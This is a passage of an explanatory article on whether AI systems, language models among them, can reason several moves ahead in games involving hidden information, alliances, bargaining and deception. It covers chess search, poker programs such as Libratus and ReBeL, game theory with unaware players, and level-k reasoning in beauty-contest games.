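# Can AI systems reason several moves ahead against people and rivals who bargain, ally and lie?

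## What does it mean to look several moves ahead?

In games and artificial intelligence, looking ahead means choosing an action by working out how others could reply, how one could answer those replies, and so on for some number of steps. Computer programs have played chess this way since the 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997. Looking ahead also helps in bargaining, coalition-building and deception, but nobody has a complete list of the possible moves there, and the people involved hide what they want. Whether AI systems can look ahead in such settings, particularly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a newer and less settled question. Most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from chess.

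### Game trees and working backward

A game tree is a diagram of every sequence of moves that can follow from a position. It has a branch for each legal move, then branches from each resulting position for each legal reply, and so on until the game ends in an outcome with a known payoff.

Suppose you can play L or R, your opponent replies once, and the game ends. After L, the opponent's possible replies leave you with 3 or 5 points. After R, they leave you with 2 or 9. If your gain is the opponent's loss, the opponent will pick whichever reply is worse for you. That makes L worth 3 and R worth 2, so L is the better move, even though the highest possible score, 9, comes after R.

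Backward induction means starting from the final positions and carrying their values back to the present one. Under the minimax rule, you carry back the smallest value where the opponent chooses and the largest where you choose. Here that gives max(min(3, 5), min(2, 9)) = max(3, 2) = 3. A longer game adds more layers of min and max, in the order the players move.

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, described how a machine could apply this method. Chess has no element of chance once play begins, and both players see everything, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw with best play. In principle, a machine could find out which by working backward from the end of the game. Shannon also showed why no machine will do this from the opening position. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and games of about 40 moves a side, there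 are about 10<sup>120</sup> variations, and a computer that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move.

### Why depth is expensive, and how programs afford it

Later counts put the average nearer 35 legal moves per position. Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply. Four plies, two moves by each side, give 35 × 35 × 35 × 35, or about 1.5 million sequences. Two more plies bring the total to about 1.8 billion.

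Much of that work is unnecessary, as the small example shows. Once you know that L is worth 3 and find that one reply to R leaves you with 2, you can stop examining R, because the opponent can hold you to 2 or less whatever the other reply is worth. Alpha-beta pruning applies this shortcut throughout the tree, and it always returns a move as good as the one full minimax would find. How much it saves depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If the best ones come first, a four-ply search has to evaluate only about 2,450 of the 1.5 million final positions, so the program can search roughly twice as deep in the same computing time.

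A chess program has to stop searching long before checkmate, so it needs a value function, an estimate of how good a position is. Shannon sketched one that counted a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. He warned that such a formula misleads in the middle of an exchange, when a player who has just taken a queen seems far ahead even though the opponent will take one back on the next move. He proposed following these sequences until the position is quiet before applying the formula.

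Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* how Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, combined these parts. It ran a heavily optimised alpha-beta search with a hand-tuned value function. For endings with six or fewer pieces (sometimes seven), where backward induction can be completed, it looked up the best move in tables that programmers had computed by working backward from the end of the game.

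The same paper introduced AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that used no human chess knowledge except the rules. It relies on a neural network, a mathematical function whose many adjustable numbers are set by training. The network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result between −1 (loss) and +1 (win). A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses both outputs to run a series of simulated games, each following one path down the tree from the current position. At every step, the simulation favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, it adds the network's estimate of the result to the running average for every move on the path. In training, the program runs 800 simulations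 and then picks its move according to how often they went through each candidate. As the textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the move probabilities reduce how many moves the search considers at each position, and the value estimate reduces how far ahead it has to look.

AlphaZero learned by self-play (playing against itself). After each game, training adjusted the network to predict the result better and to imitate the search's choices, so a better network guided the next search. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The depth and amount of search are therefore poor guides to strength on their own, because a good sense of which lines deserve attention can replace a lot of calculation.

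### What chess supplies

All these methods draw on features of chess. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to generate the position after each imagined move and to recognise when a game was over. Both players see the whole board, and the game has a definite end with a score that nobody disputes.

Chess also has two players with exactly opposed aims, which makes it a zero-sum game. One number is enough to describe a position for both players, and a program can predict its opponent's move by working out what it would play from the other side of the board. In the example with L and R, the only reason to reject R was the assumption that the players' aims were opposed. Suppose instead that R is a joint venture that benefits you both, so the reply worth 9 to you is also the one your opponent likes best. R is now the better move, provided that you have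 understood what the other person wants and can believe what they tell you. Hidden cards, roles or intentions make looking ahead harder still, because the player no longer knows which position to search from.

Shannon hoped that work on chess would lead to machines for "making strategic decisions in simplified military operations", but simplified operations leave out much of what real ones involve. Seventy-six years later, Google DeepMind gave the same gap between games and reality as its reason for adding poker and Werewolf, a game in which hidden "werewolves" must deceive the other players, to Game Arena, its public platform for matches between AI models. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that real-world decisions seldom rest on the perfect information of a chessboard.

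### Lookahead, recursion and persistence

In ordinary speech, somebody who "thinks several moves ahead" may be doing any of three different things.

**Lookahead depth** is the number of future moves, one's own and others', that a player works through before choosing. A manager wants a new project approved in June. She foresees that the finance department will ask for a trial, that the trial will need sales figures, and that the sales team will be too busy to supply them in spring, so she asks for them in February. The manager has no opponent, and lookahead does not even require other people. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* measured it with a puzzle in which one person traces a path across a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solves some grids, but others require planning up to eight gems ahead.

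**Recursion depth** is the number of layers of "I think that you think that I think" that a player works through. A member of parliament threatens to resign her seat over a bill. The party whip, who must get the votes, thinks she believes he is terrified of a by-election, and he concludes that she is bluffing. Only one decision is at stake, and it will be made today. Adding another layer of beliefs about beliefs would not help the whip see any further into the future.

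**Plan persistence** means keeping to a plan or a consistent story over many turns, and revising it when the evidence changes. For example, a minister who intends to run for the party leadership in the autumn might deny it all summer, give journalists, donors and colleagues the same account, and quietly abandon the bid when a much stronger candidate enters. The plan may be simple, but it is hard to avoid contradicting himself over forty conversations and to notice that the situation has changed.

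A player can have one of these abilities without the others. The chess engine Stockfish searches many moves ahead but has no representation of what its opponent believes. A shrewd judge of character may see through a bluff without thinking about what will happen next month. An official can spend years carrying out a plan that somebody else devised.

Some evidence suggests a similar split among current AI models. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models on ten games in Game Arena. Fifteen AI researchers rated how heavily each game draws on six abilities, including search and planning, reasoning about uncertainty, and reasoning about other minds. The team combined those ratings with the match results to give each model a profile. In the first release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal overall ratings, 247 and 243 points. But Opus 5 scored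 higher on planning and beat Sol at most of the board games, while Sol scored higher on beliefs and social reasoning and won at poker and bargaining.

Each model also wrote around two to three times as much reasoning as its rival in the kinds of game it was better at, so the profiles may partly reflect where a model puts its effort. The profiles are also inferred from which games a model wins, and none of the six ratings measures plan persistence on its own. Not every model shows a trade-off. Gemini 4 Carbon, which ranked first overall, was at or near the top on all six ratings.

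### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a reasoning model has also learned to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers, and that it uses more computing power at that stage. Either kind of model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools and a memory and let it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In game experiments, the software around the model, called its harness, supplies the state of the game, the memory and the permitted actions. A model can therefore play badly because its harness failed to record who promised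 what.

Language models do not normally come with a search program like Stockfish's. Kelly describes their chess as closer to pattern recognition, which narrows the options to a few plausible moves. They may still look ahead, because a network can do some of that work internally. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero, without its tree search. The network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead and took account of more than one possible continuation, though how far ahead it looked varied a good deal with the position. Leela's network was trained only on chess, so the finding shows that language models might look ahead internally, not that they do.

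Reasoning models write out their lookahead, so researchers can measure it and test whether it affects play. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board and converted the written reasoning of 14 of them into game trees. Depending on the model, the deepest line in a tree averaged between 1 and 3.5 plies (single moves by either player). Earlier research had put human players of the same game at 4 to 6. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often, but after the team controlled for the number of candidates, greater depth had no detectable effect.

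The team then tried to predict the models' moves from the trees. For every model they fitted, a formula that valued only the position immediately after each candidate move predicted better than minimax over the full tree. Finally, they deleted passages from the reasoning of three models and had each choose again. Without the passages about its original choice, a model chose a different move in 32 to 60 percent of turns, depending on the model. Restoring only the sentences about that move's immediate consequences cut this to below 5 percent. Restoring the deeper lines as well made hardly any further difference, so the long variations the models wrote out had little effect on their moves.

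The study used one simple game and only the 14 models whose full reasoning could be inspected, which excludes the leading commercial systems of late 2026, so it doesn't establish a limit on what current models can do. The human figure is also an estimate from people's moves, since their search trees can't be observed directly, and it describes people with practice. Newcomers to a game simulate quickly and shallowly too, according to *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*. The study remains useful as a warning that a written plan may have played no part in the decision.

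### What would count as an answer

Victories alone do not show whether an AI system can reason several moves ahead against people and rivals who bargain, ally and lie. A system can also win because it knows the standard openings, writes persuasively, or faces weak opponents.

Better evidence that a system looks several moves ahead would be that it repeatedly accepts a loss now for a later gain that depends on others reacting as it predicted, even against opponents who learn from their defeats. Experimenters can also change something several moves away while leaving the next step as attractive as before. Only a system that looks ahead should then choose differently. Where the system's reasoning is visible, removing the predicted replies from it should also change what the system does.

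It would be evidence that a system does not look several moves ahead if a one-step rule predicted its choices just as well, if it forecast a rival's behaviour correctly but didn't use the forecast to choose its own moves, or if its advantage disappeared when the rules or opponents were unfamiliar. In a longer game, the evidence would also include dropping alliances for no reason and telling cover stories that later contradict themselves. A defeat is ambiguous, because the system may have foreseen the betrayal and had no good move left.

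## Why does chess-style search not carry over to alliances, bargaining and lies?

A chess program can judge a move by working backward from the positions it could lead to, because each position has a single value no matter how the players reached it. The value of a poker hand, a coalition offer or a promise isn't fixed in this way. Researchers have adapted search to games with hidden cards or pieces, and the resulting programs beat the best human players. Researchers have made less progress with coalitions, talk, and moves that nobody thought of in advance.

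### Hidden information

Chess-style search fails even in rock-paper-scissors. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates this with a variant in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. To turn the game into a tree, the paper has player 1 choose first and keep the choice hidden while player 2 chooses.

Say your opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Your rock loses 1 point to paper and wins 2 from scissors, so it is worth 2s − p on average. Paper is worth r − 2s, and scissors 2p − 2r. To avoid losing points on average whatever you play, your opponent must keep all three values at or below zero. That requires r = p = 2s, which means 40 percent rock, 40 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. The same mix protects you. When you both use it, you are in equilibrium, which means neither of you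 can gain by changing strategy alone.

A program that searches one move ahead as player 1, using the equilibrium value of the position after each move, scores rock, paper and scissors at 0 each. These equal scores don't show that it should play them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, so it has no reason not to play rock every time. An opponent who notices will then play paper and win a point each round. Searching to the end of the game by minimax is no better. Minimax assumes player 2 can see player 1's covered choice, so it scores rock at −1 and paper and scissors at −2, and the program again plays rock every time.

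The zeros hold only as long as player 1 mixes properly. When information is hidden, the value of a move depends on how often the player would make it and, in poker, with which cards. If you bet only with the best possible hand, everybody folds when you bet, and you win very little. So the right play with the cards you hold depends on how you would have played other cards. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, describe chess-style search as "fundamentally broken" in games with hidden information.

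The fix is to search over beliefs, meaning each player's probabilities for what the others are hiding. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) explain this with a thought experiment in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*. Two players each receive one of 52 cards and take turns to fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On your turn you announce how likely you would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, 156 numbers in all, and the referee picks your action using the numbers for your real card. Both players hear the announcement and can use it, along with the action, to work out how likely you are to hold each card. If you announced that you would always raise with an ace but only one time in ten with a two, a raise makes each ace ten times as likely as each two.

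The two games are strategically identical, even though neither player has a secret in the new one. A position in the new game consists of the public record and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a position does have a single value. A program can therefore look ahead from one set of probabilities to the next, using a value function that takes them as input, much as AlphaZero's takes the arrangement of chess pieces.

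*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) applied this to two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. Whenever the program has to act, it works out a fresh strategy for the next few actions by repeatedly playing them against itself and shifting towards the actions that would have done better. Where the search stops, a neural network takes the probabilities of each player holding each possible hand and estimates what each hand is worth. Thirty-three professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack, which won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, compared with the 50 that professionals consider a sizable margin.

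A chess program can analyse an endgame without considering the rest of the game tree, but a poker program that plans again only for the part it has reached may give its opponent a reason to play differently earlier on. Brown and Sandholm (2017) dealt with this in Libratus, which starts from a rough strategy for the whole game. When it plans a later part in detail, it lets an imaginary opponent choose, for every hand, between playing on and taking what that hand would have earned under the rough strategy. If playing on against the new plan earns no more, the opponent gains almost nothing by steering play there. Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, becoming the first program to defeat top specialists at the same form of poker.

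A program has to estimate a real opponent's probabilities, and small errors can lead to large losses. Suppose a program playing second in the scissors game calculates that player 1 chooses rock 40.01 percent of the time and paper 39.99 percent. It may then treat paper as a best response (the action with the highest expected payoff), play it every round, and lose 2 points whenever player 1 chooses scissors. ReBeL, the poker program that Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues built, avoids this by stopping its calculation at a random moment and acting on the strategies it has at that point. The team proved that, averaged over these random stops, the program comes close to equilibrium play in any two-player zero-sum game. ReBeL learned the value of beliefs entirely by self-play.

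*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) then used one algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive they see only occasionally. The algorithm beat the strongest openly available poker program and the leading Scotland Yard program. It also played chess and Go well, though not as well as AlphaZero.

All these programs need a list of everything the other player might be hiding. That list has 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em and more than 10<sup>33</sup> arrangements in Stratego, where each side secretly arranges 40 pieces. DeepMind (2022) considered tree search too hard to scale to Stratego. Its program DeepNash played without tree search and reached the all-time top three on the online platform Gravon.

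Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) returned to using search in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, has one network that chooses moves and evaluates positions, and another that predicts the hidden pieces. Before each move, it samples likely arrangements from the second network, plays the candidate moves forward 40 plies, and shifts probability towards the moves that turn out well. In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, it won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, while Ataraxos did not adapt to him. Training it cost a few thousand dollars.

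Similar results now exist for games played in real time. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network to play Generals.io, a war game with hidden information. It beat the game's two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

Hidden information by itself is therefore no longer a barrier if programmers can build a fast and accurate simulator of the game, a condition Sokota and colleagues state themselves. Nobody can build such a simulator for a coalition negotiation. Ataraxos also relies on beliefs it learned from self-play, so it estimates what a copy of itself would be hiding, even when its opponent plays differently. This does little harm in Stratego, because a strategy close to equilibrium is hard for any opponent to beat, but equilibrium gives much less protection in games with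 more players.

### More than two players, or partly shared interests

In a two-player zero-sum game whose rules favour neither side, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent, even one who knows it in full, so you don't have to predict what your opponent will do. If the game has several equilibria, you and your opponent don't have to agree on one, because a strategy from any of them protects you equally well. Neither guarantee holds once there is a third player or the two players have a common interest.

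In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm use as an example in their paper on Pluribus, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. With three players, any equally spaced arrangement is an equilibrium. If the ring is a clock face, the first player might plan for 12, 4 and 8 and go to 12. The second plans for 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 1, and the third plans for 2, 6 and 10 and goes to 2. Each has correctly computed an equilibrium, but they end up side by side because they chose different ones.

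Alliances are even less stable. Suppose three people must divide $100 by majority vote, and Ann and Ben agree to take $50 each. Cat, who would get nothing, offers Ben $60 and keeps $40. Ann, now left out, offers Cat an even split. Whatever the division, two of the three can both get more by agreeing on a different one. With a fixed order of offers and a deadline, backward induction would produce an answer. But the answer would depend on both, and real partners seldom settle either in advance.

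When interests partly coincide, assuming the worst is a poor strategy. Suppose two companies each have to choose technical standard A or B. If both choose A, the first company gets 2 points and the second gets 1. If both choose B, the points are reversed, and if they differ, neither gets anything. Both ways of agreeing are equilibria. If the first company prepares for the worst, it will choose A a third of the time and B the rest. This guarantees it two-thirds of a point on average, less than the full point it would get if both companies agreed on B.

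Programs have done well in some games unlike chess, such as six-player poker. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13, and won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. Its designers had no proof that it would play an equilibrium, and they argued that the sensible goal with six players was to beat strong humans consistently. But poker players each play for themselves, so the match did not test whether a program can form an alliance or survive a betrayal.

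Ataraxos also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which you see everybody's cards except your own, and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two "peasants" team up against a "landlord". In the *dou dizhu* matches, one program controlled both peasants. Two copies of a program already share conventions, but separate people have to establish them, usually by talking. The program Cicero had to establish conventions with human allies in Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game.

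### Talk and commitments

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it changes no payoff in the game tree, binds nobody and cannot be checked. It may still change what the listener does. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such a message can carry.

Suppose a department head knows how much money a project needs and the finance director does not. The director thinks every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The director wants to grant exactly what the project needs, but the department head wants 10 more. Each one's loss grows with the square of the gap between the grant and the amount they want. If the director believed any figure the department head named, the department head would always add 10, so the director can't simply accept the figure.

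In Crawford and Sobel's model, the most she can credibly tell him is whether the need is below or above 30. He responds with the middle of the range she indicates, 15 or 65. If the project needs exactly 30, she wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If it needs less she prefers 15, and if it needs more she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie about which side of 30 the need is on. If she wanted at least 25 more than the true need, he could learn nothing from her messages. Even with a difference of 10, there is a second equilibrium in which he ignores everything she says.

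A program therefore cannot assign a fixed value to a sentence, just as it cannot assign one to rock in rock-paper-scissors. A statement's value depends on who would make it and when. Search over beliefs can handle this when the message is a number and both sides know how far apart their aims are. But in most negotiations the listener also has to guess the other side's aims, and there are far too many possible sentences to list.

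Commitments change the payoffs, and Thomas Schelling made them central to his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a small party in a coalition government threatens to leave unless it gets another ministry. If the large party gives in, both get 2 points. If it refuses and the small party stays, the large party gets 3 and the small one gets 1. If it refuses and the small party leaves, both get 0. Backward induction shows that the threat is a bluff. After a refusal, the small party would rather stay and get 1 than leave and get 0, so the large party can safely refuse.

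Now suppose the small party's leader first promises on live television to leave unless she gets the ministry. If she stayed after a refusal, she would lose 2 points for the damage to her reputation and end up with −1. The large party can see that she would therefore leave, so it gives in. The promise helps her by making one of her own options worse. This works only if the large party hears the promise before it decides, and believes it. If the large party's leader has just promised on another channel never to give in, the government falls.

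The original tree did not include the television promise, so somebody had to think of it and add it as a possible first move. Backward induction can then deal with it easily, just as it can deal with bargaining in which the sides make offers in a fixed order.

### Moves that nobody listed

Poker programs face a mild form of this problem. The rules of the six-player match allowed any whole-dollar bet from $100 to $10,000, but Pluribus considers at most 14 bet sizes at a time. If an opponent bets $150 when the program has planned only for $100 and $200, it will usually search again with the new bet included. Earlier programs treated an unexpected bet as if it were a similar one on their list. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) found that calculating a new response worked much better. The problem is mild because the $150 bet was missing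 only from the program's simplified version of poker, while the actual rules allowed it and fixed what would follow from it.

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, study players who don't know that a move exists. A player who has never heard of lawsuits can't give a probability to being sued, as a player who was only unsure could, because their picture of the game has no branch for it. Their examples include companies that count on customers not knowing they can complain, and an army with a weapon its enemy has never heard of.

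In Halpern and Rêgo's simplest game, player A can stop at once, which gives both players 1 point, or pass the decision to B. One of B's options gives A nothing and B 2 points. The other leads to a result that A would prefer to stopping and that B would be happy to choose. A passes if A knows about both options but stops if A knows only about the first, which is sensible in the game as A sees it. Halpern and Rêgo therefore use several game trees to describe a situation, one for each view of it that some player might hold, and look for strategies that are best responses within each tree. They proved that such a solution always exists.

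Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper developed a related theory in which the game trees range from poorer to richer descriptions of the same situation. A player's information determines both where in the game she might be and which trees she is aware of (Schipper 2023, *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness*).

It is also possible to know every move and be wrong about what others know. Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, gives this example, in which Alice chooses a column, Bob chooses a row, and each cell shows Alice's points and then Bob's:

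| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b1** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| **b2** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **b3** | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |

If everything is in the open, the only equilibrium is a2 with b1, which gives each player 2 points. But Alice thinks Bob doesn't know about a3. Without a3, a1 with b2 is an equilibrium that gives each of them 3 points, so she expects Bob to play b2 and plans to surprise him with a3, for 4 points. Bob has found out about a3 and knows that she thinks he hasn't. He expects her to play a3 and plays b3, so Alice gets 0 and he gets 1. Both knew all the moves and reasoned correctly from what they believed, but both did worse than if Alice had kept no secrets.

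Staying silent can also be a move. In another of Feinberg's examples, Alice, a baker, plans to deliver to Bob's coffee shop on Monday. Bob notices roadworks that give her van only a 50 percent chance of arriving. Her contract lets her deliver on Tuesday at full price if something unforeseen happens. If Bob warns her, she will do that, and he will lose 2. If he doesn't, he is equally likely to gain 2 or lose 2, so he says nothing. The warning would have been worth 3 to Alice, who now averages 0. She can't suspect him of hiding the roadworks, because the game she thinks she is playing doesn't include them.

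Past experience may be a poor guide in such situations. Feinberg also describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Two players play ten rounds, each wrongly believing that the other hasn't realised cheating is possible. Both cooperate for nine rounds to avoid alerting the other, then cheat in the tenth. They could not play the same way again, because each now knows that the other is aware of cheating. Schipper (2018), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, calls games like this "self-destroying" because playing them once can change how the players see them.

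A player may at least suspect that something is missing. Halpern and Rêgo let her add a "virtual move" to her tree for something the other side might do that she can't describe, together with her best guess at how it would turn out. A government that fears an unknown weapon, for example, might seek peace because of such a guess. Halpern and Rêgo compare the guess with a chess program's evaluation of a position where its search stops. Grossi and Turrini draw a similar connection by showing that games in which players cannot see how play will end are a special case of games with unawareness, and they adapt backward induction to such games. But the player's guess has less evidence behind it than a chess program's evaluation can have. AlphaZero learned its evaluations from a great many finished games, and nobody has a comparable record of how moves that players couldn't foresee turned out.

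In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage used the term "small worlds" for the simplified models in which people make decisions. He thought it ridiculous to demand that people plan for every contingency, even for a picnic. He also doubted that anyone could give complete rules for choosing a good small world, and left the choice to judgement and experience. Language models may help here because they can suggest moves that no programmer listed, and some researchers have used this ability to build tree searches over conversations. But the program also has to estimate what would follow each move.

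### Could one write it all down as a game tree?

One might object that, in principle, a game tree could include a branch for anything people might hide, say, promise or invent. John Harsanyi supplied the standard method in a series of papers in 1967 and 1968. He added an imaginary first move in which chance gives each player a "type", which fixes what she wants and knows. You don't know whether your coalition partner is loyal or treacherous, but you know how likely each type is, much as a poker player knows the odds of each hand without seeing the cards.

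The method works in theory for hidden aims, but the probabilities it needs are harder to get than in poker, where they come from a deck of 52 cards. Nobody knows what proportion of coalition partners are treacherous, and two negotiators may start from quite different estimates.

The theorists' own results partly support the objection when players are unaware of some moves. Halpern and Rêgo point out that Harsanyi's method assumes players who are aware of every possible move, but they also prove that each of their own games corresponds to a standard one, with a matching equilibrium for every equilibrium of the original. Feinberg also found a way to translate his games into standard ones when everybody chooses once and at the same time, but the usual equilibria of the translated game allow behaviour that his own solution rules out.

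Only an observer who already knows all the moves can make these translations. Alice the baker doesn't, so she can't include the roadworks in her tree. Even a complete tree would be of little use to her. Chess has one, and Shannon showed in 1950 that no machine could work through it. A player needs a small tree that contains the moves that will turn out to matter, and Harsanyi's method doesn't help her choose them.

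### When predictions about people go wrong

Suppose you have listed the right moves and know the people involved well enough to predict each reply with 80 percent accuracy. The chance of predicting five replies in a row is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33 percent. For ten replies, it is about 11 percent. To get all five right 80 percent of the time, you would have to predict each reply with about 96 percent accuracy.

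When a chess program wrongly predicts its opponent's move, the mistake rarely hurts its position. If minimax has found the opponent's best reply and the opponent plays something else, the program's position is at least as good as the search predicted. A negotiator has no such guarantee, because an ally who does something unexpected may leave her worse off than in any outcome she considered.

The 33 percent figure assumes that the errors are independent, which they often are not. If all five replies depend on whether one colleague is loyal, and you judge that correctly 80 percent of the time, you will predict all five replies correctly 80 percent of the time. But when you misjudge the colleague's loyalty, you may get all five wrong.

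A robust plan does not need to predict the exact sequence of moves. Suppose a minister needs five votes and has five allies, each of whom will independently stand by her with probability 0.8. She wins 33 percent of the time. If she recruits three more allies of the same kind, she wins 94 percent of the time, even though she still cannot predict which of them will desert her.

Some poker programs build this kind of robustness into the search. In a method by Brown, Sandholm and Amos, the simulated opponent can choose among several ways of playing the rest of the game when the search stops. The program has to find a strategy that holds up against all of them. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors would fail this test, because the opponent could switch to paper. Pluribus gives each player four ways of continuing: its own general strategy, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more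 often. Even a few options can represent many strategies, because the opponent can choose separately at each stopping point. Ten options at 100 such points make 10<sup>100</sup> strategies. The first program to use the method, which played two-player poker, beat two earlier champion programs while running on a single four-core processor.

Planning for a list of possible continuations protects a player only against those continuations, not against a betrayal that nobody imagined. Guarding against every betrayal on the list can also backfire, because an ally who sees the player preparing for betrayal has less reason to stay loyal. Planning again after each reply, as chess programs do, corrects many mistakes with little effort. It helps less when a negotiator has already told an ally her secrets before discovering that she misjudged him.

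## How many steps of "I think that you think" can models take?

To predict what people will do, you often have to work out what they expect others to do. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices are closest to the average. A reader who wants to win predicts what the others will choose, and a shrewder one predicts what the others expect each other to choose. In a 1936 passage quoted in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* (2014), Keynes wrote that he believed some people practise "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of this reasoning. Economists have since designed games in which a player's choice suggests how many of these steps they took, and researchers now give the same games to language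 models.

### Two-thirds of the average

In the best-known of these games, everybody in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average will be about 50, so you should pick 33. If you expect the others to pick 33 for the same reason, you should pick 22, and the next steps are 15 and 10. This reasoning stops only at 0, the equilibrium.

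The level-k model measures recursion depth by the number of these steps a player takes. A level-0 player doesn't think about the other players. A player at any higher level assumes that everyone else is exactly one level below and plays the best response, so a level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)<sup>k</sup>. This involves no lookahead, since everyone chooses once and at the same time.

It is a little odd for a level-3 player to think that everybody else is at level 2. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, which is determined by its average, and an average of about 1.5 fitted many experiments. With that average, 22 percent of players are at level 0, 33 percent at level 1 and 25 percent at level 2. A level-2 player therefore expects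 two level-0 players for every three at level 1. She expects an average pick of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she picks 26.7 instead of 22.2. A level-3 player picks 23.9 instead of 14.8. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) connects the two models with a single number that sets how much weight players give to levels further below their own.

Rosemarie Nagel published the first experiments in 1995. Her students' first guesses averaged 36.73, and none of them picked 0. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (Wang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 36.56 from 72 students, who were also asked to explain their guess to a teammate. Eleven showed no strategic reasoning. Of the 35 who gave a starting point for their reasoning, only 13 started from exactly 50, and the average starting point was 57.6. A guess of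 33 may therefore be one step from 50 or two steps from 75. Even so, researchers usually interpret the human results as one or two steps of reasoning.

### The 11–20 game

In 2012, Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game with a more obvious starting point. Two players each ask for 11 to 20 shekels and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20.

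A level-0 player asks for 20, the largest amount. A level-1 player responds to 20 by asking for 19, which earns 39. A level-2 player responds to 19 by asking for 18, which earns 38, and a level-3 player responds to 18 by asking for 17, which earns 37. This chain eventually loops back to 20, because nobody can undercut 11 and the best response to it is 20. In equilibrium, players must randomise, and they ask for 15 or 16 half the time.

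In the original experiment, 6 percent of people asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17. About three-quarters asked for 17 to 19, as if they had taken one to three steps.

Inferring a player's level from their choice can still be misleading. In a version of the game by Jacob Goeree and colleagues, the amounts are in a row of boxes, running from 19 down to 11, with 20 at the right-hand end. A player earns the bonus by picking the box just to the left of the other player's. Level 1 should pick 11, level 2 should pick 12, and only level 9 should pick 19. Yet people mostly pick 19 or 20. When Wang, Ahmed and colleagues repeated this version, 31 players showed no strategic reasoning in their messages, and eight of them suggested 19. Those eight had probably not thought nine steps ahead, since 19 is attractive just for being a large number.

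### Models in the classic games

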